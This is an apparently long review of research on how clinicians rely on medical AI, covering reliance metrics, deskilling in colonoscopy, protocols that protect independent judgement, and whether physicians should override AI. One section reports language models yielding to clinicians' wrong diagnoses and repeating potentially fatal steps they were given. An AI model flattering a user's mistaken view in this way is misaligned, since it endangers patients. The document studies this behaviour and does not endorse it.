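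High rates alone don't prove independence. A doctor might spot wrong answers by looking at the confidence scores beside them, without weighing the patient's evidence. Calculating the rates also requires knowing the correct answer, and an accurate tool is wrong so rarely that a study may have few cases from which to calculate RSR. Studies of clinicians are also rare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them tested novices.

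### When the AI cites its sources

Many medical language models now display passages from guidelines or textbooks beside their answers, which should help doctors judge independently because they can check the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. In the test with doctors, they used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers.

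Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, even if they thought that answer was wrong. They could then keep or change their own answer. The researchers didn't tell them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

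Average accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% confidence interval 67.0% to 74.5%) to 82.6% (80.0% to 85.2%). Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, its advice had matched the physician's right answer, so physicians sometimes abandon a right answer even without bad advice.

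RAIR was 64.3% (56.9% to 71.4%) and RSR was 64.6% (51.0% to 78.4%). The total of about 129% means the physicians could to some extent tell good advice from bad. The results were very different when Chanda and colleagues separated the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
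|---|---|---|
| RAIR: adopted CORA's right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| RSR: kept their own right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they adopted it in 77% of the cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and gave up their own correct answer in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong. They therefore accepted bad advice almost as often as good advice. The passages that seemed to support a wrong answer may often have covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to answer the question.

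Trusting a supportive citation was still a reasonable strategy, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first column of the table. Physicians who saw no support resisted bad advice very well, but they also rejected CORA's right answer 33 times out of 50. The danger is that physicians may feel they have checked the answer when they have only checked that a passage is on the same subject.

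The experiment does not prove that citations caused physicians to give up right answers. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to rate a passage as supportive. The 34.8% figure is also based on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. The interval for the 25 decisions without a supportive citation is well above that, at 79.2% to 100%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

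The gain in accuracy has a similar weakness. Every physician answered alone first and with CORA second, so some may have improved simply by thinking again. The experiment had no group that saw answers without citations, and none that looked up the guidelines without CORA. The questions came from exams, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. Newer models make fewer mistakes. GPT-5 with the same search system answered 93% of the wider question set correctly. A doctor using it would see fewer wrong answers, but might be no better at recognising them.

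### Losing the skill to judge alone

A clinician can reach a conclusion without the AI only if they know how. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through reliance on a tool that does the work. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from never-skilling, in which trainees use the tool so early that they never acquire the ability. Both matter under California's AB 1979, which protects professionals' ability to exercise judgement. That ability could decline even in a hospital that lets doctors override all of the AI's advice.

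The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared the detection rate in examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

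The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. The rate fell at all four centres, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison centres without AI and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or the doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers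 had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing examinations that used it with unaided examinations by doctors whose performance without AI had already worsened from using it. But detection rates would also be lower both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

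Even if AI was the cause, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it. A lapse of attention when the AI is off would harm patients as much as lost skill would, but it might be much easier to reverse.

Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these differences was statistically significant.

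The Norwegian trial only partly contradicts the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that much of what AI adds is the detection of very small adenomas, and a count of larger polyps would miss a decline in finding those. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors used it on some days and not others. Still, the Norwegian trial is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill.

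*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues. Over three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies, the study found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while those with lower rates did not change. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

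None of these studies tested never-skilling, since all the doctors could already perform colonoscopies. The closest evidence comes from the seven less experienced doctors in Norway, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 examinations. They found larger polyps in 31.9% of patients before AI and 39.5% with it. After its removal the figure was 36.3%, but the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in that phase, and almost all of the apparent gain over the starting level disappeared once the researchers accounted for who performed each examination. The tool helped the doctors while it was on but did not teach them to find more polyps alone. A trainee who uses AI from the first examination might fare worse, because they would have no earlier skill to return to.

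## Protocols that keep the clinician's assessment independent

A clinician who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer practises judging independently and leaves a record of it. Hospitals can arrange this by controlling when each answer appears and who can see it. They can also change the form of the AI's advice.

| Protocol | Steps | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician first | The clinician records a view, sees the AI's answer, then keeps or changes the view | A first judgement free of the AI's influence | Time to record a view in every case |
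| AI first | The clinician sees the AI's answer, then examines the evidence and decides | An AI analysis free of the clinician's influence | The clinician may never form a separate view |
| Blind double reading | Clinician and AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and a third person settles disagreements | Both first answers | The third person's time |
| AI only on disagreement | The clinician records a plan, and a message appears only if the AI's answer differs | The clinician's attention | Silence can look like approval |
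| Options or evidence | The AI lists possible treatments or relevant facts, and the clinician chooses | The clinician's freedom to choose | More to read, and a list can mislead too |

### The order of clinician and AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two protocols. The trial randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards.

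The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

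The trial therefore gives no reason to expect clinicians to score better when they go first. But GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, so the physicians had few of its mistakes to catch, and catching mistakes is the main purpose of an independent view. Recording the clinician's view first also lets a hospital calculate RAIR and RSR, which it cannot do if the AI's answer comes first.

Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's does not guarantee that a clinician's final diagnosis will be independent. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave physicians 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then revised their answers after seeing the AI's. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the AI's answer from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in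 the first group and 45% to 62% in the second. But the first group's final diagnoses correlated more strongly with the AI's (0.72 to 0.88) than the second group's did (0.29 to 0.75).

Physicians who have finished a case may treat the AI's answer as a correction, while those who have it from the start may use it as one clue among several. The groups were small and contained different people, so the gap may also reflect who was in them. Everett and colleagues suspect the opposite effect, that advice persuades more when it comes first. They cite *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's findings either immediately or after making a provisional decision.

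Clinicians who write their own plan first can still benefit from the AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading AI advice. The share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, mainly because the physicians added things they had left out. The study came from Google, and a Google model graded the plans.

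Patients may also prefer that physicians form their own view before consulting AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about a consultation trusted the physician less if AI had helped with the diagnosis, unless the physician had formed a view first.

### When the clinician's view steers the AI

When the clinician assesses the case first, entering that assessment into the same chatbot can bias the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not.

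Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in 61 published cases, using 21 versions and settings of eight language models. Each model first analysed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. Another left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might take, some of them dangerous.

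With the expert's list, the share of answers that repeated at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The rate at which the models included the correct diagnosis also rose, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though they may have copied it from the list. With the misleading list, that rate fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed at its high reasoning setting.

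The models also repeated some of the misleading steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting. A doctor who proposed such a step and then saw it in the AI's plan could easily take the match as confirmation.

A model that resists bad arguments can also resist good ones. When a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time, while versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when those versions gave a wrong diagnosis, they accepted a correct argument against it only about 27% of the time. Newer models have replaced many of those in the study, so a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

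Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's list before sharing their own reasoning with a model that is easily swayed. Clinicians can follow this advice and still assess the patient first if the software hides the list until they have recorded their own view. They can record it in a field that the AI cannot read while the AI analyses the patient's data, and the software can then reveal both answers together. Any discussion with the AI should come after that.

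Keeping the AI's assessment separate from the clinician's is harder when the AI reads the whole patient record, because earlier notes may already contain the clinician's opinion, such as "probably viral". Removing those notes would also remove useful observations. If the opinion has to stay in, it helps to add a sentence in which the clinician admits to being unsure. In tests on three models, this recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert lists.

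### Blind double reading

Breast screening programmes have long used two readers. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two radiologists typically interpret each mammogram independently, and disagreements go to arbitration, although programmes differ in how they arbitrate and what information readers share. An AI can replace one reader. To keep the protocol blind, the radiologist must not see the AI's marks, and the arbitrator should ideally not know which reading came from the AI.

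Suppose a radiologist and an AI read 1,000 mammograms, ten of which show cancer (the numbers are invented). Both find seven of the cancers, each finds one that the other misses, and both miss the tenth. They also disagree about 60 healthy women. The arbitrator reads the 62 mammograms on which they disagree, and can add at most one cancer to the eight that the radiologist found. The arbitrator never sees the tenth cancer, because both readers missed it. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, makes the same point that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers do not share them.

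If the radiologist had seen the AI's reading first, they might have dismissed the cancer that only they found, and arbitration could not have caught it. Yet in *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, 14 of 17 radiologists wanted the first reader to have access to the AI. Nine of the 17 would give priority to human judgement in a disagreement, which would largely defeat the purpose of a neutral arbitrator.

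### Showing the AI only when it disagrees

Having a third reader for every disagreement is expensive, and many clinics don't have the staff. An AI that runs in the background and interrupts only when it finds a problem costs much less. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an assistant at Penda Health that works roughly this way, with green and yellow responses as well as red alerts. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that a randomised trial of the assistant found better treatment plans but no significant drop in treatment failures.

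A plan can be unsound even if the AI gives no warning. The AI may have missed the same problem as the clinician, or the clinician's note may have steered it towards agreement. In a safer design, the AI reaches its own answer without access to the clinician's plan, and separate software compares the two.

Showing clinicians that two assessments agree may be riskier than showing them nothing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined one estimate from photos with another from the car's specifications. People followed the AI more when they could see that its two estimates agreed, even though the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the estimates agreed. Seeing the estimates disagree did not change people's decisions. Doctors may behave differently from laypeople pricing cars, but a green tick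 showing agreement beside a diagnosis could have a similar effect.

Another approach is to show the AI's answer only when the clinician is unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed this for cases that an AI does not read alone, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. His team had found that using AI to read chest X-rays did not improve the accuracy of 227 radiologists on average. Using AI worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse. However, under this approach a clinician who is confident but wrong would never see the AI's answer.

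### Options instead of a recommendation

Hospitals might also hope to preserve independent reasoning by having the AI offer several options, so that the clinician has to choose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in an experiment with 228 complete responses from US critical care physicians. Each physician read four to six written patient cases and chose how to manage the patients' fluids and whether to give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

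The researchers based the descriptions on six complex cases from real hospital records. Five sepsis experts, who did not see the AI's advice, rated each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each patient, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating. The AI estimated the risk of death for each treatment from how many of 100 similar past patients had died. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice and had each physician decide one randomly chosen case without advice.

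| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received a single recommendation made significantly better choices than those who were told which options to avoid, but none of the three forms of advice differed significantly from no advice. The AI was weak on these patients, although its recommendations had looked better than doctors' actual decisions across 6,928 past patients of all kinds.

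When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment 38.8% of the time, for example keeping the suggested fluids but adding a vasopressor. Without advice, they chose one 25.5% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose neighbouring treatments much less often than they did without advice.

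The single recommendation still misled some physicians. Physicians chose exactly the suggested treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% without advice. The increase was not significantly smaller when the suggestion was poor.

The other forms did less to help physicians avoid bad advice. When the AI listed poor options to consider, the share of physicians who chose one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When it listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, the share who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

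A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and most of them had received a single recommendation. Some of those who received several options were confused when the options conflicted. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation leaves physicians more attention for the patient. They added the analysis of neighbouring treatments after collecting the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. The experiment also did not test whether a recommendation works better after the physician has recorded a view.

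### When explanations help

An AI's explanation could help a clinician reject a wrong answer by showing the mistake behind it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

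| GPT-4's output | Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

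Radiologists were most accurate when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures do not support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. When it listed possible diagnoses, the first was right in 65%. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

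Radiologists shown the list of five did worst when the AI's answers were wrong. They may have felt that the AI had already considered the alternatives for them. The 80% figure comes from only a few cases, but like the sepsis experiment, it suggests that offering more options does not make clinicians more independent.

Explanations are more useful when the clinician can check them. An endocrinologist can check a claim that a nodule contains calcium at a marked spot, but not a claim that it resembles thousands of cancers in a database. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to verify a claim was a better predictor of appropriate reliance on AI than the presence of an explanation. They also cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The dermatology physicians who used CORA similarly resisted most wrong answers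 when they saw no support in the cited passages.

### A disagreement about the thyroid nodule

Suppose the hospital has the endocrinologist follow a full protocol when she assesses the nodule. She scans the patient's neck with the AI's output hidden. She records the features that guide the biopsy decision, which *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment* lists as composition, brightness, shape, margins and calcifications. She writes that the nodule is mostly fluid, dark, wider than tall and smooth at the edge, with a few bright specks that look like harmless crystals. She enters her first view as "benign cyst, no biopsy, fairly confident", and the software timestamps and locks it.

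The AI has meanwhile analysed the images without access to her notes. Its answer, "highly suspicious", now appears with a box around the specks, which the AI has classified as calcium. Her answer and the AI's differ only on the specks, so she knows to check them.

She has good reason to take the flag seriously, because some tools distinguish harmless findings from dangerous ones better than doctors do. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* studied 1,009 nodules at one centre. Of the nodules that a needle biopsy found benign, radiologists had classed 701 as high-risk and the AI-assisted system 172. The system still gave a high-risk classification to every nodule whose biopsy showed cancer or suspected cancer.

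The endocrinologist scans the specks again from another angle. Crystals in thick fluid usually leave a bright, tapering trail on the image, and small calcium deposits usually do not. She sees a trail behind two specks but is unsure about the third, so she asks a colleague to read the images. The colleague is not told what she or the AI concluded, or that they disagree. The colleague also reports crystals in a benign cyst. If the colleague had found calcium, the endocrinologist would have discussed a biopsy with the patient.

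The endocrinologist explains the disagreement to the patient, and they agree to repeat the scan instead of a biopsy. Her final note reads: "First view benign cyst. AI flagged specks as calcium. Rescanned: trails behind two of three, consistent with crystals. Second reader, blind to both opinions, agrees. No biopsy; repeat ultrasound in 12 months." If the nodule later proves to be cancer, the note will show what she knew and why she overrode the flag.

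The protocol might take the clinician ten extra minutes and her colleague five, which is too long for an appointment with four minutes left. A hospital could require clinicians to record their first view of every nodule, since that takes perhaps a minute, and use a second reader only when a rescan does not settle a disagreement.

### Scheduled unaided practice

Recording a first view helps maintain skill only if the clinician takes it seriously. Someone who knows the AI's answer is about to appear may enter a careless guess. Hospitals could also schedule regular sessions without AI. Once a month, for example, the endocrinologist could read 20 old scans with known results, get her score and review her mistakes. Trainees could do this before they first use the tool, and more than once a month afterwards.

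Testing doctors on old cases puts no patient at risk, but it takes up working time and cannot assess skills such as moving a camera through the bowel. To test those skills, a hospital could turn the AI off for some patients, who would then lose whatever benefit it offers. The doctor could instead finish part of an examination unaided and then check that part again with the AI on.

None of the colonoscopy studies of deskilling compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who did not. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still performed some examinations without AI. If AI caused the fall, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it, but those doctors had no known answers to check themselves against. A trial could randomly assign doctors who use AI to monthly unaided sessions with feedback or to no sessions, and compare their unaided performance a year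 later.

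## Whether a clinician should always have the last word

The protocols that protect a clinician's first view still leave the final decision to a clinician. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA* that for some tasks this will soon harm patients. Their essay is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, and both Khoslas have a financial stake in medical AI. As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets it out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

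1. AI alone will consistently outperform physicians alone on some cognitive tasks.
2. Once it does, physicians who can correct the AI will make the results worse than the AI's own.
3. Requiring physicians to oversee the AI on those tasks will therefore harm patients.

Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They exclude work tied to physical procedures, such as surgery and childbirth, which robots cannot yet do alone. According to epocrates, they call the prediction "unsettling" but say it "seems probable". The conclusion also depends on physicians adding nothing else to these tasks that would justify the lost accuracy.

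### Whether AI outperforms physicians

Emanuel and colleagues believe language models already outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Much of their evidence comes from head-to-head tests. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a similar test, published in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, that used triage notes from a Boston emergency department.

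| Test | AI | Physicians | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | History-taking rated favourably in 85% | 50% | Actors played the patients |
| OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9% | The 20 physicians saw only 302 of the cases |
| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, 56 difficult cases | About four times as many correct diagnoses | | Physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
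| OpenAI's o1-preview, 76 emergency cases | Exact or very close diagnosis in 67% | 55% and 50% | Two physicians, written notes |

Some of these tests understate what doctors can do, because a hospital doctor can look things up and examine the patient. Others understate what AI can do, since most of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues reviewed did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that most such studies use simulated or neatly structured cases, so they don't show that AI is safe or effective in real care.

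Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors once somebody has collected the facts. He doubted that AI could collect them itself, and cited an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which it diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written summary. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache" of a patient's life could reach the AI as a "bad headache". This criticism is fair, but real patients also leave out details that they don't know are important.

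Emanuel and Baker-Butler's better answer is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were rated better than those of the physicians who then saw the patients, even though these physicians had access to the AI's recommendations. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were virtual and mostly for simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and that the physicians who did the rating were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and those patients would still have needed a clinician.

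Better recommendations do not always make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites the Kenyan trial at Penda Health, in which improvements in recorded plans did not lead to fewer treatment failures. That trial did not test AI alone, but a 2023 randomised trial comes closer. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The AI may have done better mainly because it could adjust doses more often than a clinic can, but that would still be a good reason to use it.

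The first premise is well supported for diagnosis from written information, and that support will probably grow as models improve. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, including cases with atypical features. There is still little evidence for or against the premise in the whole care of real patients.

### Whether adding a physician makes the results worse

The main support for the second premise is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. Every experiment measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The table compares the combination with people or AI alone, whichever did better, using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A g of about 0.5 counts as a medium-sized effect.

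| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| People better alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI 73% and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in their meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as clinicians usually do.

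Two of the experiments with physicians fit this pattern. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who worked with it. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, the physicians were better than the AI, and seeing its single recommendation did not make them worse.

The experiments behind the average differed widely, and most were not about medicine. Emanuel and colleagues therefore also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker than the second premise, because a physician who merely matches the AI does no harm. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the same meta-analysis found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. Teams also did better when clinicians considered the AI's output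 alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. For an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI took different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments could explain this.

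Participants in such experiments rarely learn when the AI fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where the AI explained its answers, combinations with this feedback tended to beat the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.30), while those without it did clearly worse (g = −0.31). No experiment assigned the feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that do. Clinicians may be poorly placed to learn this way because they often never find out how a patient fared after they overrode an alert, though hospitals could tell them.

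The second premise therefore describes what has usually happened, and better training or design might change that. Emanuel and colleagues compare medicine to chess, where AI alone had surpassed the best human-AI teams by 2017. But unlike a chess program, which has complete information about the position, a medical AI may lack facts that the doctor has.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when they know the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Emanuel and colleagues report that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. They also blame deskilling, though the evidence for it from colonoscopy is mixed.

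When clinicians have the last word, patients can lose the benefit of a more accurate AI. In Pranav Rajpurkar's chest X-ray study, radiologists gained nothing on average from AI help. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates diseased patients from healthy ones, but they gave its output too little weight.

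The same clinician can show both algorithm aversion and its opposite, automation bias. A cardiologist might dismiss an AI's good advice about a heart tracing and then accept its bad advice about a rash. Telling clinicians to trust the AI more would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so the important measure is how often their overrides are right.

### When an override helps

Three quantities determine whether a clinician improves on the AI:

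- a is the share of cases in which the AI is right.
- c is the share of the AI's errors that the clinician corrects.
- d is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the clinician spoils by replacing them with a wrong answer.

The final answer is right when the clinician leaves a correct output alone, which happens in a(1 − d) of cases, or corrects an error, which happens in (1 − a)c of cases. Adding the two gives:

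joint accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a, the accuracy of the AI alone, only if (1 − a)c is larger than ad. In other words, the clinician must correct more errors than they introduce. Solving for a gives the break-even point:

a < c ÷ (c + d)

Suppose a clinician corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 0.50) and wrongly changes one in twenty of its correct outputs (d = 0.05). The break-even point is 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients on either side of this point.

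| AI alone | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 90.5% |
| 97% right | 15 of 30 | 48.5 of 970 | 93.65% |

The clinician is equally skilled in both rows, but the better AI gives the clinician fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. To break even with the AI that is right 97% of the time, a clinician who corrects half of its errors could spoil no more than about 1.5% of its correct outputs.

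The invented Doctors A and B each assessed 100 thyroid nodules with an AI that was right on 80 of them. Doctor A corrected 6 of the AI's 20 errors and spoiled 5 of its 80 correct outputs, which gives a break-even point of about 83% AI accuracy. The AI was below that point, so Doctor A's changes raised accuracy slightly, from 80% to 81%. Doctor B corrected no errors and spoiled 11 correct outputs, and at those rates would lower the accuracy of any AI that was ever right.

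Automation bias lowers c, because clinicians accept more of the AI's errors, and algorithm aversion raises d. Both values can also change as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and clinicians who seldom see the AI fail may stop checking, so c may fall. These clinicians may also override the AI less often, which would lower d. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the c and d it measured for one version apply to the next.

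### When some errors do far more harm

Accuracy counts a fatal overdose and a needless blood test as one error each. To allow for the difference, let r be the average harm of the AI errors that the clinician corrects, divided by the average harm of the errors that the clinician introduces. Overrides then reduce total harm if:

a < rc ÷ (rc + d)

When the AI is right 97% of the time, the clinician corrects 15 errors and introduces 48.5. The clinician still does more good than harm if r, the harm of a corrected error relative to an introduced one, is above about 3.2. If the corrected errors are mostly dangerous doses and the new ones mostly unnecessary tests, r could easily be 10. The AI accuracy at which overrides do as much harm as good would then rise from 91% to 99%.

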